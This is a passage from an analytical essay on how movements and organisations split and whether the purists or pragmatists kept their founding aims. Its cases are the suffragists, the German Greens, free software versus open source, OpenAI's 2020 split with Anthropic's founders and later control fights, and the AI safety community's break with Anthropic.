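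By 1890 the Fifteenth Amendment was twenty years old, and younger women saw little reason for two organisations. They merged that February as the National American Woman Suffrage Association. Gage refused to join, complaining that Anthony had pushed the merger through without properly consulting the members and that, to please conservative Christian women, the new body would drop every cause except the vote. Gage thought the church was a main source of women's subjection. She founded the Woman's National Liberal Union, with the separation of church and state as a central aim, but it soon faded.

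Her forecast was good. In 1896 the merged association voted by 53 to 41 to disown *The Woman's Bible*, in which Stanton and others criticised scripture's treatment of women. At a 1903 meeting in New Orleans, its leaders agreed to let southern branches set their own terms, which in practice let them exclude Black women. The narrower programme did not bring quick results. Four states had given women the full vote by 1896, and no more did so until 1910.

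The movement divided again in 1914, when Alice Paul's Congressional Union split from the National American. Paul's group became the National Woman's Party, and from January 1917 its members picketed the White House. Police arrested about 500 of them, and some of those imprisoned went on hunger strike. Carrie Chapman Catt, who led the much larger National American, disowned the pickets. She organised state campaigns and lobbied President Wilson, who endorsed a federal amendment in January 1918. Nobody planned this division of labour, and both organisations later claimed credit for the 1920 victory. The pickets may have made Catt look reasonable by comparison (a radical flank effect), but New York's vote for women's suffrage in November 1917 also gave Congress a strong reason to act.

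Ellen DuBois argued in *Feminism and Suffrage* (1978) that the 1869 split forced women to build an independent movement instead of depending on abolitionists. Angela Davis, in *Women, Race and Class* (1981), emphasised the harm to Black women, whose interests neither wing put first. Both can be right. In 1921 Alice Paul declined to make Black women's exclusion from the polls in the South a priority for her party, saying it was a question of race rather than sex. Most Black southerners of either sex could not vote until after the Voting Rights Act of 1965. The equal suffrage promised in 1866 therefore took almost a century to achieve, and neither successor organisation was mainly responsible for it.

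### The German Greens in office

When the Greens entered West Germany's parliament in 1983, they tried to avoid the oligarchy Michels had described by making deputies give up their seats after two years. They abandoned the rule in 1986, partly because it kept removing people who had just learned the job. By then the party had two main wings. The Realos (realists) wanted to govern with the Social Democrats, and in 1985 one of them, Joschka Fischer, became environment minister in the state of Hesse. The Fundis (fundamentalists) thought joining a government would make the party defend a system it had set out to change.

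Many of the most determined opponents of compromise left in two groups. The eco-socialists Thomas Ebermann and Rainer Trampert left in the spring of 1990. In December the western Greens won less than the required 5 percent of the vote and lost all their seats in the national parliament. The next April, after a conference that made the party's structure more conventional, Jutta Ditfurth left with several hundred supporters and founded the Ecological Left. Although her group left after an electoral defeat, the Realos' experience in state governments had caused much of the argument over compromise.

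These departures sorted purists from pragmatists and probably made the later compromises easier. In the coalition talks of 1998, the party dropped its demand to dissolve NATO, according to Green Left. A party conference at Erfurt on 7 March 1999 still opposed military operations on NATO's authority alone. Seventeen days later, NATO began bombing Yugoslavia without a United Nations mandate, and most Green deputies supported the bombing.

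By the time the party met at Bielefeld in May, it could keep its old position only by risking its place in government. The Irish Times reported in *Fischer could quit after Green war vote* that party leaders had warned that Fischer might resign as foreign minister if delegates demanded an unconditional end to the bombing. RFE/RL reported that the debate was so angry that a few delegates came to blows.

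Fischer told them that the Greens were "no longer a protest party", but he based his case on principle. He argued that his two principles, "never again war and never again Auschwitz", belonged together and were the reason he had joined the party, and that there could be no peace while killings and expulsions continued. His opponents could reply that this argument would justify many wars, and that bombing had not stopped the expulsions.

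The delegates gave him less than he wanted. The winning motion, as printed in Blätter, acknowledged that the humanitarian disaster had grown since the bombing began, ruled out a ground war, and rejected "historically questionable" comparisons with German fascism. It also stated that there was no single correct answer and that members who disagreed could go on working together. NATO did not make the pause in bombing that the motion called for, and the Greens stayed in the government.

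On 6 June about 500 dissidents and supporters met in Dortmund to set up a rival network and passed a resolution calling the Greens a party of war. The World Socialist Web Site (1999), which had no sympathy for Fischer, still described the meeting as a failure. Christian Ströbele and Claudia Roth, who had sponsored the losing motion at Bielefeld, stayed in the party. Roth became its co-leader in 2001. Ströbele failed to get a safe place on the party's list in 2002, ran in a Berlin constituency as a critic of Fischer, and became the first Green to win a constituency seat in the national parliament.

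The party had given up its opposition to NATO and its refusal to support combat, and in 2001 it backed sending troops to Afghanistan as well. In return it got several laws that it could not have passed from opposition:

- Producers of renewable electricity received guaranteed prices from 2000.
- Many children born in Germany to foreign parents gained citizenship at birth, also from 2000.
- Same-sex couples could register partnerships from 2001.
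- A law of 2002 put into effect the agreement to phase out nuclear power, though far more slowly than the founders had demanded.

The Greens can claim only part of the credit for closing the reactors. A government without them extended the reactors' life in 2010, then reversed itself after the Fukushima accident of 2011. The last reactors closed in April 2023, when the Greens were back in office.

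The people who left kept their principles but had little effect on national policy. Ditfurth's group has won only a few local seats. Mut, a later splinter party founded in 2017 by a Green member of the Bavarian parliament, dissolved in April 2026. Ströbele's experience suggests that, at least in this party, purists had more influence by staying.

### Free software and open source

Richard Stallman started the free software movement in 1983. He called a program free if users could run, study, change and share it, whatever its price. He wanted people to stop using software that denied them these freedoms. His General Public License uses copyright law to require anyone who distributes a modified version of a program it covers to pass on the same freedoms.

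In January 1998 the browser company Netscape announced that it would publish its source code. Several programmers saw a chance to win over other companies and met in Palo Alto on 3 February, where Christine Peterson of the Foresight Institute, a think tank, suggested the term "open source". The Open Source Initiative (2006), which the programmers Eric Raymond and Bruce Perens founded that month, recalls that those present wanted a label distinct from the philosophical and political one, "free software". But in Red Hat's *How I coined the term 'open source'*, Peterson says the problem with "free software" was that newcomers thought it was about price, and that its politics were not the issue.

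The publisher Tim O'Reilly then held a summit of leading developers in April. He did not invite Stallman, whom he had found inflexible over email. According to Williams's *Free as in Freedom* (2002), nine of the fifteen attendees voted for "open source", and all agreed to use it with the press. Stallman considered adopting the term but had rejected it by the end of the year.

In *Why Open Source Misses the Point of Free Software*, Stallman concedes that nearly all open source software is also free software, and that the new term brought in many users and businesses. But he objects that people who choose a program because it works well will switch when a company offers them a better proprietary one, unless someone has taught them to value freedom for itself. A manufacturer can also sell free code inside a device that blocks modified versions, so that the source is open but the device's owner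 can't make use of it. Stallman says this is true of many Android products.

Raymond (1999), in *Shut Up And Show Them The Code*, replied that the two sides disagreed about tactics and rhetoric rather than principles. He credited Stallman with much of the software they all relied on, but called him "one fifteen-year long continuous disaster" as an evangelist to the mainstream. Companies that had dismissed Stallman as a communist were now investing, which Raymond attributed to fourteen months of better marketing.

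Raymond's evidence was weaker than he made it sound. Netscape made its decision before anyone at the Palo Alto meeting had proposed the new name, and Linux was already spreading during an investment boom. He also stood to gain financially, since his shares in one Linux company were worth $36 million on paper in December 1999. He answered worries about corruption by saying that programmers whom money could seriously distract had already left. But he was right that open source had room for people who shared Stallman's ideals. Perens, who wrote the open source definition, was one of them. He later resigned and regretted that the organisation had set itself up against Stallman.

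The separation was orderly and in some respects amicable. Stallman once called a developer who sold a proprietary version of his own program a "parasite", but he says the enemy is proprietary software, not open source. Members of the two camps still write programs together, and their organisations have campaigned together on software patents.

The pragmatists kept the rules for free software but dropped the reason for them. Perens based the Open Source Definition on free software guidelines he had drafted for Debian, a version of Linux, and the Initiative has barely changed it since, apart from adding a clause in 2004. Open source has clearly succeeded commercially. Black Duck's *OSSRA addresses common open source questions* (2025) reports open source components in 97 percent of the codebases the company audited, and the 2026 edition found them in nearly all, according to Help Net Security's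 *Open-source security debt grows across commercial software*. However, these are one vendor's audits of commercial software, much of which is proprietary. Companies are building nonfree products from free parts, which is roughly what Stallman feared.

Stallman's organisation, the Free Software Foundation, has the same aim as in 1985 and does not claim to have achieved it. *A message from FSF president Ian Kelling* (Kelling, 2025) promises to continue "until freedom wins" and describes a new project to replace nonfree code in phones. The foundation received two gifts worth $900,000 that year, a small sum compared with what companies spend on open source. Yet Linux, which most of those companies use, is still under the second version of Stallman's licence. Its developers declined to move to the third, which forbids locking modified versions out of a device. Companies that don't share Stallman's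 beliefs are therefore still bound by the older licence, but they only have to do what its text requires.

### Does an early or friendly separation protect the aims?

The three tests give different answers for almost every group:

| Group | Written aims | Conduct at a cost | Goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fellowship of the New Life | Kept until it dissolved | Little tested | Very limited |
| Fabian Society | Broad aim kept, public ownership dropped | Lost allies in 1893, avoided the Boer War | Welfare state, but competition remained |
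| Stanton and Anthony's National | Women's vote kept, racial equality weakened | Anthony broke the law to vote | Women's vote, after a merger |
| Stone's American | Both kept, women's vote postponed | Accepted an amendment that left women out | Women's vote, after a merger |
| Greens who left | Kept | Gave up a share of power | Very limited |
| Greens who stayed | Pacifism weakened | Supported a war | Several major laws |
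| Free software | Kept | Refuses nonfree programs | Partial |
| Open source | Definition kept, moral argument dropped | Little tested | Very wide use, often inside nonfree products |

The Fellowship split early and on good terms but was gone within fifteen years, so an amicable separation doesn't guarantee that a purist organisation will survive. A bitter split need not ruin a cause either, since the suffragists later merged and won the vote. Purists can also defend a commitment without leaving, as Ströbele did within his party.

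These four cases can't show that separating early or on good terms protects aims in general. The friendliest separation also had the least at stake, and none of the four was both late and fully friendly, so it is impossible to tell whether timing, goodwill or neither made the difference. The Fabians have had more than 140 years to change their minds, and the Open Source Initiative only 28. All four cases are also famous because at least one side eventually succeeded, and few people would remember the Fellowship if the Fabians had failed.

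Whether a commitment survived seems to have depended more on what kind it was than on how the factions separated. Anyone can check a software licence against the Open Source Definition, and companies want the label, so the Open Source Initiative would lose its standing if it approved licences that plainly didn't qualify. The Greens had no such check for their commitment to non-violence, so members had to decide for themselves, during a war and with their place in government at risk, whether supporting air strikes was consistent with it.

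## OpenAI: a negotiated departure and a fight for control

OpenAI's founders announced in December 2015 that they would develop AI for everyone's benefit, "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". Its members have since fallen out over that aim. In 2020 seven senior people negotiated their exit and started Anthropic. From 2023 others fought for control of OpenAI, first in the boardroom and then in court.

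Most of the detail about the first quarrel comes from two investigations by journalists. Kevin Roose interviewed more than 150 people for a book and published part of the story in The Atlantic in September 2026. 龙's *一场改变AI格局的决裂！OpenAI与Anthropic的隐秘恩怨往事* and 量子位's *好多瓜！Altman与Dario闹掰内幕给我看爽了* (2026) summarise the Atlantic piece at length in Chinese. Keach Hagey and Berber Jin interviewed current and former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic for a Wall Street Journal article that To Vima reprinted. Many of the interviewees had taken a side, and some may have spoken to all three reporters, so a story that appears in both investigations isn't necessarily more reliable.

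### The "Countries" plan

The founders hoped to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. By late 2017 they needed money, because Elon Musk, a co-founder and the main donor, was withdrawing. An adviser hired by the researcher Dario Amodei suggested that OpenAI could coordinate between AI companies and governments. Hagey and Jin reported that Greg Brockman, another co-founder, saw this as a way to raise money. He thought OpenAI could sell AGI to the nuclear powers on the United Nations Security Council, so as not to upset the balance between them.

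Five people described the plan to Roose as an auction of rights to OpenAI's future AGI. Brockman and the chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, reasoned that governments would eventually take the technology from a private lab, so the lab might as well sell it and spend the money on research. The countries under consideration included the United States, China and Russia, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Reportedly Considered Deals With China and Russia and Courted Kanye West* (2026). In December 2017 Amodei emailed his colleagues that the plan would intensify an arms race, might lead to human rights abuses and would destroy OpenAI's moral legitimacy. He also considered resigning.

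OpenAI denies this. A spokesperson told The Atlantic that the company had briefly considered becoming an international project but never selling AGI to any country. Both sides could be describing the same conversations, since one person could see a project that several governments pay for and share as cooperation, and another could see it as a sale. Amodei's email is good evidence of what he objected to at the time, but weaker evidence of what his colleagues intended. His colleagues dropped the idea once Microsoft became interested in investing.

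### The merge-and-assist clause

OpenAI's charter, published in April 2018, promises that if a safety-conscious project that shares OpenAI's values comes close to building AGI first, OpenAI will stop competing with it and start helping. The charter describes a typical trigger as a better-than-even chance that the other project will succeed within two years. The promise was meant to prevent a race in the late stages of development in which both sides skip safety work.

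The promise gets harder to keep as AGI gets closer, especially for a company with investors. In 2019, while OpenAI was negotiating a $1 billion investment from Microsoft, Amodei wanted the contract to bar Microsoft from vetoing a future takeover of OpenAI by another lab. He thought a takeover was the most likely way to carry out the promise.

The contract did not include this, and accounts differ on why. According to 龙, Altman told Amodei that Microsoft had refused, and Amodei concluded that Altman had either given in to get the deal done or never raised the point, and had then lied to him. According to 量子位, Altman agreed to handle it and later let Amodei believe he had discussed it with Microsoft. Altman says he doesn't remember the dispute.

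Whoever is right, the charter's wording stayed the same, but it became doubtful that OpenAI could keep the charter's promise, because an outside investor might now be able to block it. Amodei was the purist on this question. Altman could have replied that without Microsoft's money, OpenAI would never get near AGI and so would have no lead to give up.

On openness, however, Amodei was further from the founding ideal than his colleagues. The founders had said they would encourage researchers to publish. In early 2016, before he joined, Amodei argued with Brockman about whether to tell the whole American public how fast AI might advance, and said it would be better to tell the government first. At OpenAI he later pushed for reviews of dangerous information and made much of his team's code private while the company still encouraged staff to share their research, according to Z Finance's *Anthropic创始人的“抽象”B面*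 (2026), a translation of a profile in The Information.

### Safety, distrust and ambition

Anthropic's founders have generally said that they left because of safety, and there is evidence from the time that they were worried about it. Before OpenAI began training GPT-3, its 2020 language model, Amodei's safety team feared that the model might turn out to be AGI. According to Z Finance, this fear delayed Microsoft's investment by several months. In 2019 Amodei wrote to colleagues that OpenAI's progress on safety might be temporary and that commercial pressure could override it.

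But he was not trying to stop powerful AI. In 2017 he had written a 26-page internal paper arguing that larger models would be more intelligent, and he led the work on GPT-2 and GPT-3 that bore this out. He and Altman disagreed mainly about who should decide when a model was safe to release, and whether the people deciding could be trusted to keep their word.

Distrust of Altman went back at least to early 2018. Amodei agreed to stay at OpenAI if Brockman and Sutskever were not in charge, and Altman accepted. Amodei then learned that Altman had told the two men that they could fire him if he did a bad job. In 2020, when OpenAI was letting selected customers try GPT-3, Altman gave Amodei a list of them. Amodei later said he had found a second, longer list that Altman had not mentioned.

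Much of the quarrel was personal. Hagey and Jin report that Amodei was angry when Brockman and Altman arranged to meet Barack Obama without telling him, and annoyed that Brockman had discussed the charter on a podcast. Amodei and his sister Daniela, a manager at OpenAI, kept Brockman off the language project. Altman once accused the siblings of encouraging staff to complain about him to the board. They denied it and called in the executive he had named as his source, who knew nothing about it. Altman then denied having made the accusation.

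In March 2020 Brockman wrote a long review accusing Daniela of abusing her power, and she rebutted it point by point. Other colleagues found Dario Amodei difficult because he tended to present his view as the safe and moral one, which made anybody who disagreed seem not to care about safety. Some at OpenAI still think the Amodeis wanted power and used moral language to get it.

Amodei's requests are probably better evidence about motives than what either side says now. If he had mainly wanted status, his promotion in late 2019 should have helped. Altman made him vice president of research and promised him the same publicity as Brockman and Sutskever, but Amodei left a year later. His final conditions included power for the safety team to stop product releases, according to Roose, and a direct line to the board, according to Hagey and Jin. He also said he could not work with Brockman.

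The release veto and the direct line to the board would have protected Amodei against a chief executive who broke promises, as would the clause he had wanted in Microsoft's contract. Distrust therefore fits well as a motive. But the veto and the direct line would also have given him a great deal of power, and the board included Daniela's husband, Holden Karnofsky, so the evidence can't rule out ambition. Concern for safety is also hard to separate from distrust, because a member who believes the leaders will abandon precautions under pressure has no reason to accept their assurances about safety.

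Amodei expected Altman to refuse the veto and hoped the demand would push him to compromise, according to Roose. He and his allies had meanwhile set up a private chat channel called BATNA, negotiators' shorthand for "best alternative to a negotiated agreement." They used it to discuss which researchers to take, how to raise money and how many chips they would need. In Hirschman's terms, they used a threat of exit to strengthen their voice, and left when the threat failed.

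### The terms of separation

The group hired lawyers to negotiate what its members called "The Divorce", with Daniela leading for them. As 龙 reports, the two sides agreed on the following terms:

- The departing group had a few weeks to recruit the OpenAI employees it wanted.
- After that, it would not solicit OpenAI's staff for a year.
- It could take some internal research documents.
- Neither side would disparage the other in public.

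Under the deal, the founders got staff and material without a lawsuit, and OpenAI got a limit on how many people it would lose. OpenAI had little legal power to keep employees, because California law voids most contracts that stop them from joining a competitor. They therefore had less to lose by leaving than the congregations that had to give up their buildings.

At an online staff meeting in December 2020, Amodei announced that he and six others were leaving to start an organisation focused on safety. Jack Clark, the head of policy, typed that he loved everyone. Seconds later OpenAI removed all seven from the meeting, cut off their email and locked their laptops. Nearly a dozen other employees left with the Amodeis within weeks, by Hagey and Jin's count.

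Amodei had described his alternative in a last memo at OpenAI. He contrasted a "market" company, which tries to improve the world by selling products, with a "public-good" company, which does safety research and deals with the dangers and opportunities of AGI. The ideal mix, he wrote, was three-quarters public good and one-quarter market. Anthropic began in 2021 with a plan for a laboratory of about 50 people, and its founders estimated that building AGI would cost roughly $10 billion. It later became one of OpenAI's main rivals.

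The separation was orderly but not amicable. Amodei has called Altman and OpenAI "evil" in internal messages, and when OpenAI's board crisis began in 2023, a communications executive asked him to delete the messages. In 2026 he compared the legal battle between Altman and Musk to the fight between Hitler and Stalin. At a summit in New Delhi that February, the speakers joined hands for a photograph, but he and Altman touched elbows instead.

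The companies do sometimes cooperate. In the summer of 2025, each tested the other's models for dangerous behaviour and published the results. They later neared an agreement to stress-test each other's AI, according to The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI*. Ehsan (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI*, reports that the deal collapsed after reaching the contract stage. Personal hostility may not have been the reason, since competitors also have commercial secrets to protect.

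### The board dismisses Altman

In 2019 OpenAI set up a for-profit company to raise money, which the nonprofit's board controlled. The directors had a duty to the mission rather than to investors. On 17 November 2023, four of the six directors dismissed Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them.

*The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of a book by Hagey, gives one of their reasons. In the winter of 2022, Altman told the board that a joint safety committee with Microsoft had approved three controversial changes to GPT-4, OpenAI's next model. Helen Toner, a director, later found that the committee had approved only one. Sutskever, also a director, told three board members that he didn't think Altman was "the guy who should have the finger on the button for AGI", according to Slashdot's *Is the Altruistic OpenAI Gone?*, a summary of an Atlantic article by Karen Hao.

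The board had the legal power to dismiss Altman but could not run the company without its staff. Microsoft offered to hire him and anyone who followed, and more than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave. Sutskever signed it too and said he regretted his part in the dismissal. Altman was chief executive again within five days. Toner and Tasha McCauley, who had also voted against him, left the board, and Sutskever lost his seat. Like the Italian deputies Michels described, Altman came back stronger because his followers had shown that they wouldn't work without him.

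The employees had several reasons to revolt. The board gave them almost no explanation, many of them admired Altman, and they were about to sell shares at an $86 billion valuation. We can't say how much each reason mattered. Sutskever testified in 2025 that Toner had told executives that letting the company collapse could be consistent with its mission. That is a purist's position, and she may have been right under the charter, but it gave employees no reason to stay.

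Sutskever testified that the directors also discussed merging with Anthropic and putting Anthropic's leaders in charge. Anthropic did not go ahead. This was probably the closest OpenAI has come to joining another lab, although the directors considered it because of a dispute over leadership, not because of Anthropic's progress towards AGI.

In March 2024 the new board published a summary of an outside law firm's review. The firm found that Altman's removal resulted from a breakdown of trust rather than concerns about product safety, and that his conduct had not required it. The new directors had commissioned the review and never released the full report, so critics had some reason to discount its findings. But even the old board's public statement was about candour and didn't mention safety.

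### Safety staff leave, and the price of speaking

No faction left in November 2023, but many people who worked on safety left over the next year. In May 2024 Sutskever and Jan Leike resigned. They had led a team working on how to control AI smarter than people, and OpenAI had promised the team a fifth of its computing power. Leike wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products" and soon joined Anthropic. Sutskever founded his own company, Safe Superintelligence.

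That month Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI had been asking departing employees to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise it. Anyone who refused could lose equity they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had lost confidence in the company's caution, declined to sign and expected this to cost him about 85 percent of his family's wealth.

Altman said he was embarrassed and hadn't known about the threat to people's equity. Vox then published company documents he had signed that allowed OpenAI to take equity back. He may not have read them closely, but several other executives had also signed related papers. OpenAI said it had never taken back anyone's vested equity and wouldn't do so. It removed the non-disparagement promise from its standard paperwork and released former employees from it unless the promise had been mutual. The release may therefore not have covered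 Anthropic's founders.

Both the 2020 terms and these agreements secured silence, but Amodei's group had lawyers, a strong bargaining position and a matching promise from OpenAI, while an individual employee in 2024 was handed a form to sign and could lose a lot of money. Hirschman treated exit and voice as alternatives, but former employees often have the most useful things to say about a company, and these agreements threatened them with financial loss for speaking. Kokotajlo kept his equity in the end, and that June he and other current and former staff of frontier labs publicly asked for a right to warn people about risks.

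### Musk's lawsuit

Musk's departure also followed a struggle for control. In 2017 he and the other founders discussed turning OpenAI into a for-profit company, and he wanted to own a majority of the shares and be chief executive. The others refused, partly because they feared that one person might control AGI. He left the board in February 2018 and started a rival company, xAI, in 2023.

Musk sued in 2024, accusing Altman and Brockman of turning a charity into a business for their own benefit. His lawyer told the jury that the two men "stole a charity", and OpenAI's lawyer replied that Musk "didn't get his way", according to The Next Web's *Musk loses OpenAI lawsuit*. Musk wanted the court to undo OpenAI's reorganisation and remove Altman and Brockman. He also wanted OpenAI and Microsoft to give up as much as $180 billion, SiliconANGLE (2026) reported.

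On 18 May 2026, after a three-week trial in Oakland, the nine jurors deliberated for about two hours and unanimously found that Musk had sued too late. Under the three-year limit, the outcome depended on when he learned, or should have learned, of the alleged breach. OpenAI created its for-profit arm in 2019, but Musk dated the breach much later, pointing to Microsoft's $10 billion investment in 2023. According to the Daily Journal, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers had twice refused to dismiss the case on this ground before trial because his timeline, if true, put his claims within the limit.

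The verdict was advisory, but the judge adopted it immediately and said "a substantial amount of evidence" supported it (Michigan Public, 2026). Musk's lawyer reserved the right to appeal, which the judge suggested would be difficult (Fortune, 2026).

The jury didn't decide whether OpenAI was a mission-driven nonprofit, though OpenAI's lawyer said afterwards that the facts showed it was. Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* reports that the jury never considered whether the founders had broken their promises, or OpenAI's defence that Musk had himself acted improperly by trying to hire its staff for a rival.

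Another trial is due in Fort Worth in March 2027, according to 华尔街见闻's *OpenAI与马斯克年内第二次庭审交锋* (2026). Musk's companies accuse OpenAI of conspiring with Apple to monopolise the chatbot market. Apple settled in September 2026. The case is about competition, so it is unlikely to establish who kept to OpenAI's founding aims.

### Who can claim a charity's assets

Unlike a company, a charity has no owners. The law requires its directors to use its assets for its stated purposes, and usually leaves enforcement to the state attorney general because the charity is meant to benefit the public. OpenAI's nonprofit was incorporated in Delaware and headquartered in California, so both states had authority over it.

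| Possible claimant | Legal ground | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Departing staff, such as Anthropic's founders | None to the charity's assets, only to pay and equity they had earned | A charity has no owners to divide it |
| A donor, such as Musk | The donor gave money on trust for a particular purpose | Proving the terms of the gift and suing in time |
| A director of the nonprofit | Breach of the directors' duty to the charity | A director who is outvoted or removed may lose the right to sue |
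| The attorneys general | Their duty to protect charitable assets | They may prefer a settlement to a trial |

Musk gave OpenAI about $38 million according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026), or $44 million according to The Next Web. Even if he had won, money recovered for a charitable trust would ordinarily go to charitable purposes, not to the donor.

In 1904 the House of Lords decided who had kept to the Free Church's founding principles. An American judge could in principle decide whether OpenAI has kept to its own, since the rule against judging religious doctrine doesn't protect a secular charity. No judge has done so yet, because Musk sued too late and his case ended before that question was decided.

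### The 2025 restructuring

The attorneys general had more influence on the outcome than Musk did. In December 2024 OpenAI proposed turning its business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company that must also consider a stated public purpose. Under the plan, the nonprofit would have lost control. Former employees, law professors and others urged the two states to block the plan. In May 2025, after discussions with both attorneys general, OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would stay in control.

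The restructuring took effect on 28 October 2025. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received 26 percent of the company, a stake then worth about $130 billion, and the right to appoint and remove the company's directors. Microsoft held about 27 percent. The attorneys general obtained several promises about safety in return for not objecting. The company's directors must consider only the mission when they decide safety and security questions, and a committee of the foundation's board can halt the release of a model.

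That last power resembles what Amodei had demanded for his own team five years earlier. But it belongs to a committee of part-time directors, who depend more on what staff tell them than researchers inside the company would. The power would matter most, and be hardest to use, when a release was worth a great deal of money.

The foundation gave up something as well. Under the 2019 structure, investors' returns had a cap, at 100 times their money for the earliest ones, and the nonprofit was to receive everything above the caps. Suppose, to keep the arithmetic simple, that all the caps added up to $1 trillion and there were no other claims:

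| Total returns | Nonprofit's share under the caps | 26 percent share |
|---|---|---|
| $0.5 trillion | $0 | $0.13 trillion |
| $1.35 trillion | $0.35 trillion | $0.35 trillion |
| $10 trillion | $9 trillion | $2.6 trillion |

The new arrangement is better for the charity if OpenAI does moderately well, and worse if OpenAI becomes as valuable as its founders thought AGI might make it. The foundation also received a right to more shares if the price rises more than tenfold over fifteen years, which would probably make up only part of the difference. OpenAI could reasonably argue that investors would not have supplied enough money if their returns had stayed capped. Critics could reply that the founders wrote the caps for the possibility of enormous profits, and that the public loses most from giving up the caps if those profits arrive.

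### Scoring the two disputes

| Condition | 2020 departure | Fight for control |
|---|---|---|
| Indivisible prize | No, the leavers could build another lab | Partly, there was one chief executive but board seats and shares could be divided |
| No safe exit | No | No, though speaking freely could be costly until May 2024 |
| Armed factions | No | No |
| No outside authority | No | No |
| War or outside enemy | No | Commercial rivals only |

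The later fight over control of OpenAI was longer and more public than the 2020 split, perhaps partly because control was harder to divide than staff and documents. The people who lost the argument in 2020 thought they could do better elsewhere, but Altman's opponents on the board had no comparable alternative because their influence came entirely from their seats.

We can learn little from either dispute about what makes splits violent. No faction in a lab has an army, and all of them are subject to courts they don't control, so two of the five conditions never varied. People who believed that humanity's future was at stake, and called each other evil, hired lawyers rather than using force. This is some evidence that high stakes and moral certainty aren't enough to cause violence, but it is weak, because anyone who had used force would have gone to prison and lost the company.

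AI itself could change this. In October 2026 Altman told employees about three ways the industry might develop advanced AI safely, according to The Information's *Altman Describes Three Endgames for AI*. In one, a single firm "melts everyone else's GPUs", the chips that AI runs on. In another, the rival labs merge, according to 新智元's *奥特曼曝出SI三大终局！最强AI只剩一家，否则熔掉全世界GPU* (2026). A merger would be close to what the charter promised in 2018. A firm that could destroy its rivals' chips might also be able to ignore a court, which would give the rivals a reason to act before it gained that power.

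## The AI safety community's break with Anthropic

Anthropic's founders hired most of their early staff from the AI safety community, as Nolan (2026) reports in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*. For most of the next five years, the company counted the community among its closest allies. On 19 November 2026, the day Anthropic's shares began trading, more than 100 people gathered outside its San Francisco headquarters to demand a ban on recursive self-improvement, the use of AI systems to build more capable ones with little human direction.

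People in the AI safety community had long favored two strategies. One was to build advanced AI carefully, stay among the leading developers, and get rivals and governments to adopt the careful lab's safeguards. The other was to stop the race to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, until somebody knew how to make it safe. While superintelligence seemed far off, people could support both strategies because they needed much the same things, such as money, a worried public and research on alignment (making AI behave as its developers intend).

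### The statements of 2023 and 2025

The Center for AI Safety's one-sentence *Statement on AI Extinction Risk*, published in 2023, says that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, like pandemics and nuclear war. It didn't commit its signatories to a policy, and Sam Altman, Dario Amodei and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, signed it alongside people who now campaign against their companies.

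The Statement on Superintelligence of October 2025 called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be built safely and kept under control, and until the public clearly supports building it. Max Tegmark, a physicist who chairs the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, says he invited the chief executives of all the US frontier labs to sign and none did. Several employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed.

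A chief executive could sign the 2023 statement without changing the company's plans, but signing the 2025 statement would have meant asking governments to forbid those plans.

### Two camps or two plans

Tegmark concluded that the community had split into two camps. People in Camp A think superintelligence is inevitable, because of capitalism, weak regulation or China, so they want their own company or country to build it first and safely. People in Camp B think nobody should race to build it. In his experience, Camp A tends to prefer voluntary commitments, while Camp B wants binding safety standards like those for medicines. He thought most politicians had missed the distinction because they only asked whether someone was for or against AI.

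Several readers objected that naming the sides would help create them, since people would defend their side instead of thinking about the question. Another replied that the two groups already wanted incompatible things, and that their shared label had made this hard to see.

Many people fit neither camp, so not signing the statement is poor evidence that someone wants to race to build superintelligence. One reader favoured a global agreement but wanted safety research to continue in case the agreement failed, and thought a relatively responsible developer shouldn't stop alone. An OpenAI employee refused to sign because "superintelligence" had no agreed definition and a ban might drive development into secrecy. Someone else would have signed if the statement had asked only for scientific consensus.

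One critic of Tegmark's scheme proposed talking instead about two plans, both of which the same person can support. Plan 1 is to get an international agreement to stop the race, and Plan 2 is to make the arrival of superintelligence go as well as possible if the race continues. The critic added that Plan 2 gets far more money, so an extra donation to Plan 1 might do more good even if Plan 1 is less likely to work.

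The plans can still interfere with each other. If hundreds of safety experts work on Plan 2 inside the labs, the public may conclude that the danger is manageable. The critic also suspected that some people who say they are pursuing Plan 2 mostly want status, and have persuaded themselves that they must win the race for everyone's sake. Others in the discussion thought this was unfair to colleagues who understood the argument that alignment is very hard but weren't convinced by it.

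"Plans" seems to better describe what people believed in 2025, but a company can't carry out both plans if one of them requires it to stop.

### The case for working at Anthropic

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith spent almost seven years at Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work. In November 2025 he left to help Anthropic write the document that describes how its model, Claude, should behave. He explained his reasons at length in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*.

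He argued mainly that frontier labs are better placed than outsiders to do certain useful things. They can study alarming behaviour in the most capable models and publish the results, show rivals what good practice looks like, and give governments credible evidence of danger. He thought Anthropic was unusually likely to do these things, and that their value outweighed the harm Anthropic did by speeding up the race. He was less sure of this than he wanted to be, but he also thought that a person can do good inside an organisation that does harm overall. Although he supported restraining AI development, he thought safety research had to advance as well, because giving that research time is much of the reason for restraint.

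Invented numbers can illustrate the trade-off. Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 20 percent if an existing lab builds superintelligence first and 10 percent if a careful newcomer does. If the newcomer has a 30 percent chance of being first, the overall risk falls to 0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 20 = 17 percent. But if its arrival makes every lab hurry and adds three percentage points to both risks, the benefit disappears. If the newcomer's risk is 18 percent instead of 10, it lowers the overall risk by only 0.6 points, and very little extra hurry would cancel that. Much of the dispute about Anthropic is over how much safer it is than its rivals and how much it has accelerated them.

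Carlsmith conceded a great deal to the other side. He put the chance that this technology destroys humanity's future in double digits, and wrote that neither Anthropic nor anyone else had an adequate plan for building superintelligence safely. The only viable justification he saw for trying was that somebody else would do it otherwise. He thought that no company would have permission to try in a wiser world.

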